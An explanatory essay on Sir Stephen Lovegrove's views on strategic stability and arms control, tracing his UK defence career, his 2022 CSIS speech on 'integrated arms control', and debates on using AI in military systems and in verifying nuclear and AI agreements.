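# Stephen Lovegrove on strategic stability, arms control and emerging technologies including AI

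## His career and the defence reviews of 2021

Sir Stephen Lovegrove is a British civil servant who ran the UK Ministry of Defence from 2016 to 2021 and then served as National Security Adviser until September 2022. His views on weapons and technology matter because he held those posts while the UK was rewriting its defence policy, and because he used a July 2022 appearance at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to argue for a new kind of arms control to deal with the weapons he expected to emerge.

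Lovegrove came to defence through banking and the civil service rather than the armed forces, diplomacy or intelligence. After a few years in media consultancy, he joined the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, later part of Deutsche Bank, in 1995, and headed its European media team by the time he left in 2004. He then moved to the Shareholder Executive, which managed the government's stakes in businesses, and became its chief executive. From February 2013 he ran the Department of Energy and Climate Change, where he was responsible for negotiating the deal on Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station with Chinese investors. He took over at the Ministry of Defence in April 2016. Boris Johnson made him National Security Adviser from 24 March 2021, and he stayed until 14 September 2022, a few days into Liz Truss's premiership. Since April 2025 he has been the Prime Minister's Special Representative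 on AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, the UK and the US.

Lovegrove came to military technology as a dealmaker, so most of what he said about technology before 2022 concerns who owns it and how the state should buy it.

### What the two offices involve

A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a UK government department. The permanent secretary serves ministers of any party, stays in post when they leave, and shares responsibility for the department's money with the minister in charge. Lovegrove worked for four defence secretaries in his five years in the role.

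The National Security Adviser is the Prime Minister's principal official adviser on security, defence and intelligence. In *Oral evidence* (2021), the transcript of a House of Commons Defence Committee hearing on 30 November 2021, Lovegrove described his work in the role. He was secretary to the National Security Council, the group of ministers that the Prime Minister chairs. He also advised the Prime Minister, reported on progress and kept departments working to the same plan, but the Prime Minister made the decisions. As part of this work, Lovegrove chaired a meeting every day for three weeks during the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

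Officials in either post speak in public on behalf of ministers and cannot contradict them, so Lovegrove's speeches are good evidence of government policy. The choice of subject and the emphasis were partly his own, though, and he sometimes indicated when he was giving a personal view. When he told the committee that the state should be more actively involved in certain defence industries, he added that this was "a little bit more of a personal view". He also said that as a civil servant he was not keen on a high public profile, which helps to explain why the record is thin.

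### Deterrence, stability and arms control

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack, either by threatening retaliation or by making the attack likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening retaliation, which works only if enough of each side's weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. When both sides believe this, neither gains by striking first and the risk of nuclear war stays low, a balance known as strategic stability. A new weapon can upset that balance before it is ever fired, because a government that fears an enemy could find its missiles, or cut its warning time to minutes, has a reason to launch early.

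Arms control covers the agreements, rules and exchanges by which states limit weapons or their use. The widest agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China), which commit to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return get access to civil nuclear technology. Members review the treaty at periodic conferences. Proliferation, which the treaty exists to prevent, is the spread of dangerous weapons to more states or groups. Lovegrove also used the word for growth in the number and kinds of weapons.

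### The 2019 speech to the arms industry

Lovegrove's first substantial public statement on technology, *Permanent Secretary addresses DSEi*, was about procurement. In September 2019 he told manufacturers and officials at DSEI, a large London arms fair, that the defence business had reached an "inflection point". He drew on his experience as a banker in the 1990s, when he had watched satellites and the internet remake the media industry just as deregulation and new capital arrived. Not all his deals had aged well. He had floated three European Yellow Pages companies, and the British edition had gone to print for the last time earlier in 2019.

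His central claim was that many of the most interesting technologies with a military use, such as drones, lasers and synthetic biology, now come from private firms. Satellite navigation had passed from the military to civilians, but he expected that route to become very much the exception. If he was right, a defence ministry can no longer assume that it will see a new capability first or control who else gets it. He also noted that the shift raised "increasingly sharp questions" about foreign investment in British companies.

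Lovegrove mentioned AI once in the speech, when he summarised *Global Strategic Trends*, a long-range forecast by the ministry. *Global Strategic Trends* listed automation and AI alongside climate change and demographics as forces that would have a far-reaching impact on defence. His warning that the UK and its allies would find it harder to keep a competitive advantage concerned technological advances in general. That includes AI, but he made no separate argument about it and did not discuss AI and nuclear risk in the speech.

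As a remedy, he proposed a closer relationship between government and industry. He said that market forces alone would not always work and that government should be prepared to say so. Officials should be clear about which capabilities the country must own and which it can buy on the open market, and should accept that in some areas only one supplier is feasible. Skilled people should move both ways between the public and private sectors, and information technology should have a long-term plan like those ministers had already drawn up for warships and combat aircraft. In return, he asked companies to be candid and to do more to exploit technologies from outside the defence sector.

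Lovegrove's view that the important inventions come from commercial firms that have never sold to a defence ministry has held up better than his remedy, long-term partnerships with existing suppliers. Such partnerships are an odd way to reach those firms. Lovegrove saw some of this, and promised to make the ministry easier for small companies to deal with. But the programme he chose to show the new relationship at work was Tempest, a combat aircraft and a very traditional defence project.

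### What the 2021 reviews promised on AI

In March 2021 the government published two papers that set defence policy for the rest of the decade. The Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy came out on 16 March with a foreword by Johnson. Titled *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (HM Government, 2021), it set the aim of a leading edge in critical technologies, including AI. A week later Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, presented Parliament with the Defence Command Paper, *Defence in a competitive age* (Ministry of Defence, 2021), which described AI as essential to modernising defence, with uses from the battlefield to the back office.

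The headline figures were large, but they were not AI budgets. Wallace put total defence spending at £188 billion over four years, an increase of £24 billion or 14 per cent. Of that, the Ministry of Defence assigned £85 billion to equipment, and at least £6.6 billion was for research and development of every kind. James Wild, a Conservative MP, also cited £1.5 billion over ten years for a "digital backbone", the secure networks and cloud storage through which the forces would share data. AI programmes need such a backbone, as do many others.

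The Ministry of Defence's *The defence command paper sets out the future for our armed forces* included plans for a new AI centre of excellence. Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs capabilities common to all three services, would lead on applying AI and autonomy through its intelligence arm, aiming to process data and make decisions faster than adversaries. Johnson had already announced the centre to the Commons in November 2020, and the thinking behind it also predated the paper. Hew Strachan (2021), a British military historian, traced the vocabulary of both papers to a doctrine that the Chief of the Defence Staff had launched in September 2020, in which "sunrise capabilities" such as cyber, big data and AI would make up for falling numbers.

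Despite the enthusiasm for AI, Wallace warned in his foreword against cutting proven equipment "on the promise of novelty", as well as against keeping outdated equipment out of sentiment. The Command Paper also raised the concerns that Lovegrove would take up in Washington a year later. It said that hypersonic missiles and nuclear-powered cruise missiles challenged strategic stability, that adversaries were breaching or leaving the agreements meant to limit dangerous weapons, and that states had agreed few norms for cyberspace and space.

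It would be a mistake to quote the AI passages of the Integrated Review and the Command Paper as Lovegrove's opinions. Both papers appeared in his last days at the ministry, and the department he headed produced the Command Paper. But he told the Defence Committee that the Integrated Review was "the Prime Minister's document", and he treated the Command Paper as the Defence Secretary's responsibility. He did claim a hand in a third paper from the same month, the Defence and Security Industrial Strategy, saying he had been "intimately involved in the origination of that". Its theme of a more deliberate partnership with British suppliers is also the theme of his 2019 speech.

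### His evidence of November 2021

The November hearing, eight months into his new job, is the best source for what he thought of the settlement in practice. Sarah Atherton, a Conservative member, asked whether the £24 billion would just fill the hole in the defence budget. Lovegrove conceded that some of it had gone on balancing the books. He said the ministry had a programme it could not afford when he arrived (he dated his arrival to 2015; it was 2016). But he called the settlement a "fundamental reset", because the money came with decisions to buy new capabilities and retire many old ones. He said officials were tracking 148 initiatives under the Integrated Review and that most were on course, but he did not say how many involved AI.

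In the sharpest exchange, Richard Drax, a Conservative MP and former soldier, objected to cutting the army to about 72,000 while the world grew less stable. He suspected that ministers were cutting soldiers to pay for expensive equipment. Lovegrove replied that the number of soldiers is a poor measure of investment, and that what counts is having the right people with the most up-to-date equipment. He said some NATO allies kept too many troops with the wrong equipment and would probably be ineffective in combat.

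Two other members pressed the point with Afghanistan in mind. Tobias Ellwood, the chair, said that AI and drones cannot hold ground. Mark Francois said that for all the AI and high technology, "a bunch of country boys" with rocket launchers had run the allies out of Kabul. Lovegrove answered that once the US decided to withdraw, a Taliban government was always the central assumption. That is a fair account of Kabul, but it does not answer Ellwood's objection. Better equipment can offset smaller numbers in a battle between armies, but it is much less clear that it can do so in a long occupation, and Lovegrove did not argue that it could.

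He took a gloomier view of weapons in general than the 2021 papers did. Asked about Russian forces in the Arctic, he said the UK regretted and opposed Russia's new systems, including nuclear-powered cruise missiles and nuclear-tipped torpedoes, and that "an age of proliferation is dawning". He had already told the committee that there was evidence of chemical and biological proliferation too, and that new weapons were not always confined to Russia or China. He later said that the things that kept him awake included new technologies that an attacker could use without the UK being able to identify the weapon or prove who was behind it. This matters because a state that cannot identify an attacker cannot threaten to retaliate against it.

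Lovegrove mentioned AI only once, when Martin Docherty-Hughes, a Scottish National Party member, asked about China's collection of other countries' data. Lovegrove said that much of the data might be unused for now, but that this was unlikely to last. Once quantum technology "becomes real" and AI has "moved on in leaps and bounds", he said, the data would give its holders a considerable advantage, whether or not they had obtained it lawfully. He attributed the point to advisers and added, "I am no technologist".

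He did not explain the mechanism, and the two technologies would work differently. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, making stolen files readable that nobody can read today. AI needs no such breakthrough to find people, patterns and weaknesses in more material than any team of analysts could read, and it can also learn from that material. In both cases the harm appears years after the theft, when it is too late to protect the data. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it is second-hand and conditional. It concerns espionage and has no bearing on how AI might affect a nuclear crisis.

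Docherty-Hughes then blamed Western technology companies, which he thought governments had left unregulated. Lovegrove did not accept that the companies meant harm, but he agreed that their technologies posed "very significant questions" and said that people had often used inventions made for good purposes to do harm. This problem of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, follows from what he had said in 2019. If private firms make most of the new technology for civilian customers, governments will find it harder to control its military uses.

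In 2019 Lovegrove had said the ministry was making its buying "cheaper, better and faster", but at the hearing Francois told him that official assessors had rated none of its 36 largest programmes, worth nearly £150 billion, as on track for both time and cost. Lovegrove had not read the assessment. He guessed that very few had passed, and accepted that the system needed to improve.

### How the ministry's AI plans fared

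The AI plans went slowly in large part because of that buying system. In January 2025 the Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) reported that ministers and generals said AI would transform defence, while the department treated it as a novelty. The committee's members called this a "say-do gap". Witnesses knew of few AI applications that had moved from small experiments into use by the armed forces. Keith Dear, one of the witnesses, said that speeches without specifics rewarded suppliers for pitches that were "PowerPoint deep".

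The ministry's Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 gave every part of defence six months to respond with a plan, but two and a half years later only the Army had published a full strategy. The ministry also missed one of the few dated targets, which was to have cloud computing for secret material by the end of 2022. It had deliberately given AI no single owner. A one-star officer, too junior to direct the three services, headed the Defence AI Centre, which Johnson had announced in 2020. Witnesses could not tell the committee where the centre was or whether it had a building. Emma Lewell-Buck, who led the inquiry, told the Commons that the digital backbone was behind schedule too (Hansard, *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). She said that buying from the big contractors and spending 10 to 15 years on each ship or aircraft "just does not cut it" for software.

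Several of the witnesses worked for companies that sell military AI, such as Palantir, Anduril and Faculty, and these companies have an interest in the ministry buying more of it, faster, which is a reason to treat the verdict with some caution. The committee also left out safety and ethics because a House of Lords committee had covered them in 2023, so the verdict is about the speed of adoption, not whether adoption is wise. One witness compared the UK favourably with its allies, citing an estimate that it invests twice as much in defence AI as France or Germany.

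It is hard to say how much of the blame is Lovegrove's. The unit that sets the ministry's AI policy dates from 2018 and the AI centre from 2020, so the scattered arrangements began while he was at the ministry, but all the missed deadlines came after he left.

The government's reply appeared on 4 April 2025 in the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). Four days later a defence minister, Lord Coaker, said in a written answer that the ministry had over 400 AI-related projects and programmes under way. The website Parallel Parliament reproduces his answer in *Defence* (2025). The figure does not address the committee's complaint, because its members had doubted that many projects would ever reach the forces.

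By the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Defence's leaders were making the committee's case themselves. On 10 June John Healey, then Defence Secretary, and his most senior officers and officials wrote in an open letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), that the UK would lose its operational advantage unless it adopted AI faster than its adversaries. They announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce to work on intelligence analysis, the electromagnetic environment, planning and swarms of uncrewed vehicles. They also promised a new strategic approach to AI, with each area of defence setting out its own action plan. The 2022 strategy had also relied on such plans, most of which never became public, so the promise is worth little until the new plans appear with dates.

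Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe two agreements made by the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The first, in August, lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and the second, in September, is with the US on AI and autonomy. They put planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030, which is unrelated to the £6.6 billion of 2021. On 2 December the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £3.1 million contract for Arondite, a British company whose software will let the forces swap one supplier's AI model for another's. The taskforce is leading that work. The contract is tiny compared with a defence budget of £298 billion over four years, but the committee had asked for small, quick contracts with young companies.

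Criticism has meanwhile shifted from slowness to control of AI. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI, and they worry about dependence on American technology. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, objects to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. The Ministry of Defence says that after it issued a policy on dependable AI in 2024, each of its component organisations nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. Yet Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported in November that the ministry keeps no central record of where its staff use AI in writing policy, and leaves individuals to check what the AI produces. This is a narrower issue than weapons, but the gap is awkward because the ministry has just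 urged all its personnel to use AI.

In its June list of tasks, the Ministry of Defence committed to assessing how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence. This task is closer to Lovegrove's own concerns than any taskforce or contract.

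## The July 2022 speech on arms control and what it said about AI

Lovegrove set out those concerns most fully on 27 July 2022, at a 45-minute event at CSIS in Washington. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine five months earlier, and NPT members were due to begin a review conference in New York within days. The transcript, CSIS's *The Future of Arms Control, Strategic Stability, and the Global Order* (2022), contains his speech and a conversation with Seth Jones, who runs the think tank's defence programme.

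He presented the war as part of a wider contest over what would replace the post-Cold War order. He said the world was entering a "new and dangerous age of proliferation", in which weapons were becoming more destructive and easier to get. He had told MPs much the same the previous November, but in Washington he also proposed a way to deal with the problem.

### Why he thought the old balance was failing

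Lovegrove began with the 1950s and 1960s, when American thinkers such as Thomas Schelling, Herman Kahn and Samuel Huntington worked out how rival states could live with nuclear weapons. Governments wanted strength, by which he meant speed, initiative and surprise, but this conflicted with their desire for stability. The answer was to combine deterrence with arms control.

In an example with invented numbers, Country B has 100 nuclear missiles on trucks and needs 20 of them to destroy its enemy, Country A. When B sees an attack coming, it can drive three trucks a minute into the forest. A's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, so 90 trucks get away. A can find and destroy a third of those, which leaves 60. A first strike would be pointless, because B would still have three times as many missiles as it needs to destroy A.

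Suppose A gets better sensors that can find nine in ten of the trucks in the forest. Only 9 survive, too few to deter A. If A instead gets faster missiles that arrive in 10 minutes, only 30 trucks get away and 20 survive, which is just enough. With both improvements, B has 3 missiles left. A may have no wish to attack, but B's leaders can make the same calculation, and in a crisis they would have a reason to fire before they lost their missiles.

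Lovegrove thought new routes to nuclear war were opening through technology, competition in space and cyberspace, and hybrid warfare, which mixes military force with tools such as cyber attacks and disinformation. He said Russia was breaking its treaties and China was building up its arsenal while showing "disdain" for arms control. He thought NATO and the Soviet Union had come to understand each other's doctrine on when and how to use their weapons, but he saw no such understanding with Moscow or Beijing in 2022, let alone with Pyongyang or Tehran.

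Cold War strategists pictured escalation as a ladder. Kahn's had 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war, and leaders could in theory see where they stood and decide whether to climb. Lovegrove preferred a newer image, the "escalation wormhole", which he credited to Rebecca Hersman and Heather Williams, the former and current directors of the CSIS nuclear project. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), Hersman objected that the ladder assumes proportionate responses and a shared idea of deterrence. A wormhole is a sudden gap in deterrence through which a low-level dispute becomes a strategic crisis, skipping the intermediate rungs.

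Hersman described three ways this could happen. Disinformation could push leaders into hasty action or paralyse them. An attack on satellites or communications meant to blind an army might look like the start of a nuclear strike, because the same systems now often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. And a small nuclear state could drag in a large one, as Pakistan did in 1999 when its prime minister turned to President Clinton during the fighting with India at Kargil.

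The danger from shared systems is the most convincing of these, because it follows from how states have already built their forces. The danger from disinformation is less convincing. Hersman's main example is the crisis between India and Pakistan in February 2019, when false stories spread widely online and the two sides disagreed about whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16. Yet the crisis ended without a wider war, and Hersman accepts that rival stories of victory may have helped both governments to back down, though she calls that borrowed time.

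Hersman discussed AI much more than Lovegrove did. She covered faked video, propaganda targeted using AI, and AI tools that help commanders make sense of sensor data. Lovegrove used her metaphor but left these topics out.

### Four kinds of proliferation

Lovegrove concluded that the UK and its allies had to renew both deterrence and arms control. On deterrence, he wanted them to combine political, diplomatic, economic and military power, and to do more to help vulnerable states defend themselves. He recognised that arming those states could itself spread weapons, so he proposed "integrated arms control", which would cover many kinds of weapon and many more participants.

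Lovegrove sorted the problem into four overlapping categories. One was weapons that are cheap or easy to get, such as cyber weapons, simple drones, small arms, and chemical and biological weapons. Another was weapons that only the most powerful states can develop and that could upset the strategic balance. These included cyber weapons again, as well as space-based systems, genetic weapons, nuclear-powered cruise missiles, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and manoeuvrable hypersonic glide vehicles.

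Lovegrove warned that weapons held by only a few states can become common. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, had found that only three states had dedicated land-attack cruise missiles in 2001. By 2022, at least 23 countries and one non-state actor had access to them. This is the best evidence in the speech because it shows the spread of a weapon that once seemed limited to great powers.

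The remaining two categories were nuclear. Lovegrove worried that "rogue states" would build a bomb and prompt their neighbours to do the same, and that existing nuclear powers would develop new types of weapon and use them to coerce others. He singled out China for increasing both the number and the types of its weapons. When Jones raised the UK's plan for a larger stockpile, Lovegrove said that the increase was very small and was the minimum needed for a credible deterrent, which may be right, though China could say the same of its own increase.

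Lovegrove thought existing treaties were inadequate. Many covered only some weapons, assumed a clear line between civilian and military technology, or dated from a world of two blocs. Lists of controlled goods could not be updated fast enough to cover new inventions, and disinformation could corrupt the evidence on which the treaties relied. He blamed Russian violations for the loss of the treaties on conventional forces in Europe, intermediate-range missiles and observation flights (Open Skies). He did not mention that the US had withdrawn from the missile treaty in 2019, after Russia broke it, and from Open Skies in 2020, a year before Russia left. Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft (2024) describe both withdrawals in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

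### Regulating behaviour and widening the talks

Lovegrove still wanted binding treaties in the long run, but saw no immediate prospect of the major powers agreeing on any. In the meantime he offered four principles. The third, to start with dialogue, and the fourth, to renew confidence-building measures, are part of his case for diplomacy with Russia and China.

His first principle was to focus on regulating what states do before trying to limit what they own. He thought rivals were more likely to find common ground on conduct than in "tit-for-tat exchanges" about individual weapons. This mattered most in the "grey zone" of hostile acts that fall short of open war, where he wanted states to set red lines.

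His main example was space. The UK and the US had led work at the United Nations on norms for responsible behaviour there, and earlier in 2022 the US had promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Such a rule is fairly easy to police, because blowing up a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track. States can also keep the missiles, which makes the rule easier to accept but limits what it achieves.

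For cyberspace, he cited the Attorney General, who wanted states to work out which kinds of cyber operation could be unlawful in peacetime, such as disrupting the supply of essential medicines or vaccines. Neither example was new policy, since the Foreign Office had already described the space initiative and similar work on cyberspace on its blog in March 2021 (FCDO, 2021). Lovegrove's contribution was to make behaviour the starting point for arms control in general. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) later proposed something similar for the US and China.

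The second principle was to bring in more people. Lovegrove accepted that some conversations should stay between a few governments, but said the major powers could no longer negotiate strategic stability alone. He wanted talks to be "global by design" where appropriate, including countries beyond the UK's usual allies, as well as companies and technologists who understand dual-use technology and could help set its standards. This follows from his 2019 argument that private firms now make many inventions with military uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same case for people who build AI. But companies have an interest in weak standards for their own products, and he did not explain how to guard against that.

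### His one sentence on AI

AI came up in only one sentence of the speech, and not at all in the conversation with Jones. Lovegrove had just said that new technology and public sources could help states gather, share and check information. As an example, he said that the UK's new Defence AI Strategy aimed to give AI a "key role" in counter-proliferation and arms control, including verifying that states comply with agreements and enforcing those agreements. AI was not on either of his lists of dangerous weapons and technologies, although he did not claim that the lists were complete.

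The UK Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022, over a year after Lovegrove had left the ministry. The strategy covers much more than verification, on which it gives little detail. The ministry said it would use AI, where appropriate, to identify risks, improve reporting, strengthen enforcement and "allow swifter verification of potential concerns", but named no method or system for doing so.

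Most of that passage is about stopping military AI from spreading. The ministry wanted to restrict the movement of important hardware and apply controls to data, and admitted that "AI power" is difficult to measure and monitor. Lovegrove mentioned AI only as a tool of arms control, while the strategy also covered controlling AI itself.

The ministry also warned that AI could disrupt deterrence, for example by encouraging "machine-speed escalation", though it thought AI might also reduce miscalculation by giving leaders better information. It promised to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in strategic systems, and urged other nuclear states to do the same. This promise still allows AI in the warning and intelligence systems that leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. States also do not share one standard of control. SIPRI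 (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared three states, including China, and found that they used terms as different as "meaningful control" and "human judgement".

### What AI can and cannot verify

Recent work supports Lovegrove's claim that AI can help with verification, at least for nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the body watching for nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, is applying AI to remote monitoring.

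Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, have the most developed proposal. They wanted to preserve the limits in New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian strategic arsenals, which expired in February 2026. Because Russia opposed intrusive inspections, they proposed relying on satellites. AI would help find, classify and count bombers in the images, and each side would open its missile silos as satellites passed over. SALT II is a precedent, since the US and the Soviet Union kept to its limits until 1986 and relied on satellites and other intelligence instead of on-site inspections.

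The scheme has limits that better software would not remove. A satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a decoy, so it can only establish the maximum number a missile might carry. Both sides must also agree to show their weapons. And a state that wants to cheat can try to fool the software. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) examines this threat for satellite images.

AI can also help a state that is secretly building a bomb. Allison and Herzog model this as a race, with a score calculated by subtracting the world's ability to detect a weapons programme from the programme's ability to hide. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20, so the score is minus 30. A score above zero would favour the state hiding its programme. The numbers are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog say the model is not a forecast. The difference in pace matters most. They expect commercial AI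 to improve quickly, whether or not anyone intends it to help with weapons, while inspectors have tended to get better tools only after a failure, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If that pattern holds, a government that wants the benefits Lovegrove described will have to fund them before the next failure.

### Where AI would fit in his categories

Lovegrove did not place AI in his scheme, so its placement here is inferred from his argument. AI spans more than one category. Many AI tools are cheap and widely available, like drones and cyber weapons. The most advanced systems need resources that few states or companies have, like hypersonic missiles. But advanced AI can become widely available much faster than cruise missiles did, because anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it without rebuilding it.

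AI is also relevant to both of his nuclear categories. Allison and Herzog think that language models could supply some of the practical know-how that would-be nuclear states lack, though they note the counter-argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology. Existing nuclear powers, meanwhile, could use AI to find each other's weapons. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that truck-mounted missiles have been safe largely because human analysts could never search all the sensor data in time, but that machine learning is good at this kind of search. In the illustration above, the switch to machine learning cuts the number of surviving missiles from 60 to 9.

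AI does not fit neatly into Lovegrove's lists, which suggests that it is less a weapon than something that makes other weapons, sensors and decisions faster or cheaper. His account of new routes to escalation therefore suits AI better. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand launch decisions to machines, and that AI raises the risk of nuclear war through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. These points all fit within Lovegrove's framework, though he did not make them.

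### Objections to integrated arms control

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that "emerging technology" is a useful target for arms control. In his essay in the volume by Arbatova and colleagues, he complains that talk of AI tends to produce a sense of doom or opportunity without saying what a particular system can do, such as whether it makes an attack more accurate, survives countermeasures or is cheaper. He thinks that missiles and other kinetic weapons, which destroy things physically, remain the greater threat to nuclear forces and should come first.

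Much of this applies to Lovegrove. A negotiator could not draft a treaty from his categories, because they run from small arms to nuclear-powered missiles, cyber appears in two of them, and he did not say what he meant by "genetic weapons".

Perkovich also objects that states cannot limit what they cannot count, and that rivals would probably not tolerate the inspections needed to check each other's AI. Nuclear inspectors measure physical things. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside but carried different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this case with AI, for which no comparable measurement reveals in advance that a system will cause harm. A mathematical proof can show that a particular model produced a particular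 answer, but not that the model is safe. Such proofs can also be slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a test in which one took 803 seconds for a fairly small model.

Inspectors might do better to count the chips on which AI runs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Baker that this could make the problem no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before. It also reports that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that counting them does not help much once someone has released a trained model. Chip counts would be most useful for limiting very large AI projects, but inspectors would learn little from them about a small program inside a missile or a radar.

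Lovegrove's best reply is his first principle, because a rule about conduct does not require anyone to inspect software. Perkovich also concludes that arms control must focus more on behaviour, targets and effects than on "hardware or software". His essay lists a proposal from researchers at RAND, an American research institute, for the US and Russia to promise not to strike each other's nuclear command and early-warning systems in a conventional war. The promise would cover any attack, with or without AI. Such rules should also remain useful for longer. Jenkins (2023), in *Revitalizing Arms Control*, warns that states which regulate a new technology too early may lock themselves into the wrong approach, and a rule about targets depends much less on guessing how the technology will develop.

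The reply works well for satellites, where everyone can see a violation, and less well for cyber attacks, where the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible. Norms can also favour whoever writes them. Peczeli (2024) points out that great powers have often used arms control to lock in their advantages, which gives Russia and China a reason to be wary of rules that began in London and Washington.

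It works least well for AI inside a state's own warning and command systems, because other states may see no effect until the AI goes wrong in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear states report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and accept independent audits. That goes further than anything Lovegrove suggested and would require governments to open some of their most secret systems to outsiders.

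## His case for talking to Russia and China, and what followed

Lovegrove's third principle was to start building trust with Russia and China through dialogue. The UK had little trust in either in 2022, and few governments would let foreign auditors near their nuclear command systems without a good deal of it. He hoped that talks would eventually lead to binding agreements, but he told his audience at CSIS that dialogue had an "intrinsic value" even without them.

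### How talks might prevent a war

Lovegrove said years of Cold War negotiation had produced a shared understanding of doctrine that he now found missing, "particularly with China". A government that knows its rival's weapons and plans can better judge whether an alarming move, such as bombers leaving their usual bases, is a precaution or the start of an attack. He said this knowledge had given both sides more confidence that they would not "miscalculate our way into nuclear war".

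This argument holds even for two governments that hate each other, because each still has an interest in knowing what would provoke the other into firing. But they do not have an equal interest in openness. In the example of the missiles on trucks, Country B survives because A cannot find the missiles, so B would be foolish to reveal where they go in a crisis. China has the same reason for caution when a country with far more warheads asks it to be transparent.

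The Cold War record is also less reassuring than Lovegrove implied. In November 1983, after more than a decade of arms talks, some Soviet officials seem to have feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real nuclear attack. Historians disagree about how serious the scare was, but talks about missile numbers had evidently not prevented the misreading. In 1986 European and North American states agreed in Stockholm to announce large military exercises in advance and accept on-site inspections.

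Lovegrove supported President Biden's proposed talks with China, which he called an important step, but he discussed new technology only in general terms and did not propose talks on AI. He also thought dialogue should make it easier to accuse states of breaking their commitments, and said the UK would press Russia on its NPT obligations in New York the following month. Diplomats can talk to a government and also accuse it publicly, though a government that expects public criticism may be less forthcoming in private.

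### The Russian "exercise"

The Stockholm agreement is an example of the confidence-building measures that Lovegrove's fourth principle was meant to revive. These measures are exchanges of information, notifications and visits that help states read each other's intentions correctly. Lovegrove stressed their use before a crisis, when reliable and often private information can stop one side from assuming the worst. He gave the modest example of the yearly report governments can make to the United Nations on their military spending and weapons transfers. He wanted to revive the existing European arrangements and extend the approach to other regions.

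He then acknowledged the strongest evidence against his case, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which he called the clearest example of these mechanisms collapsing. When he and others asked about the Russian forces gathering on Ukraine's border, Moscow assured them that "it's just an exercise". He said they didn't believe it and were right not to. He still concluded that governments must get back to a point where such reassurances are "worth something".

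However, Russia had lied rather than been misunderstood, and better communication does not stop a government from lying. It can help to ask for something that an honest government would grant more readily than a dishonest one. Suppose London thinks an exercise and an invasion are equally likely. Moscow would call either one an exercise, so its assurance does not change the odds. London then asks to send observers. Assume that a government that is only training always agrees, while one planning to invade agrees one time in five and hopes to hide the signs. If Moscow agrees, the chance that it is only training rises to 83 per cent. If it refuses, London should prepare for an invasion.

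Europe already had rules of this sort. The Vienna Document of 2011, a successor to the Stockholm agreement, requires 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops, and observers once there are 13,000. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to demand that Russia explain its military build-up, and Russia did not come to the meeting. The rules did not prevent the war, but Russia's absence was a warning. So the Ukrainian case supports a narrower claim than Lovegrove's. Confidence-building measures can stop a war that neither side wants, but when a government has already chosen war, they can only help to expose that choice.

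### China, rival blocs and cheap technology

In the conversation after the speech, Seth Jones asked whether a new iron curtain was coming down, perhaps a digital one. Lovegrove said he would not welcome "implacably opposed blocs", and that he saw signs of a split in finance and energy as well as in information technology. He expected Russia to fall uncomfortably into China's orbit, since it would struggle to find investment or customers elsewhere. But he thought any new curtain would be "quite porous", because governments find it harder to restrict information than they did in 1946, and because China would be cutting itself off from the trade that had made it rich.

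He was more worried about standards. Non-aligned countries want to develop their digital economies and may adopt one bloc's rules and equipment merely because they are cheap. He wanted the UK, the US and others to offer these countries a "more benign information environment". The same argument could apply to cheap AI models, though he did not say so. He also warned against assuming that the rest of the world would agree with the West about Ukraine.

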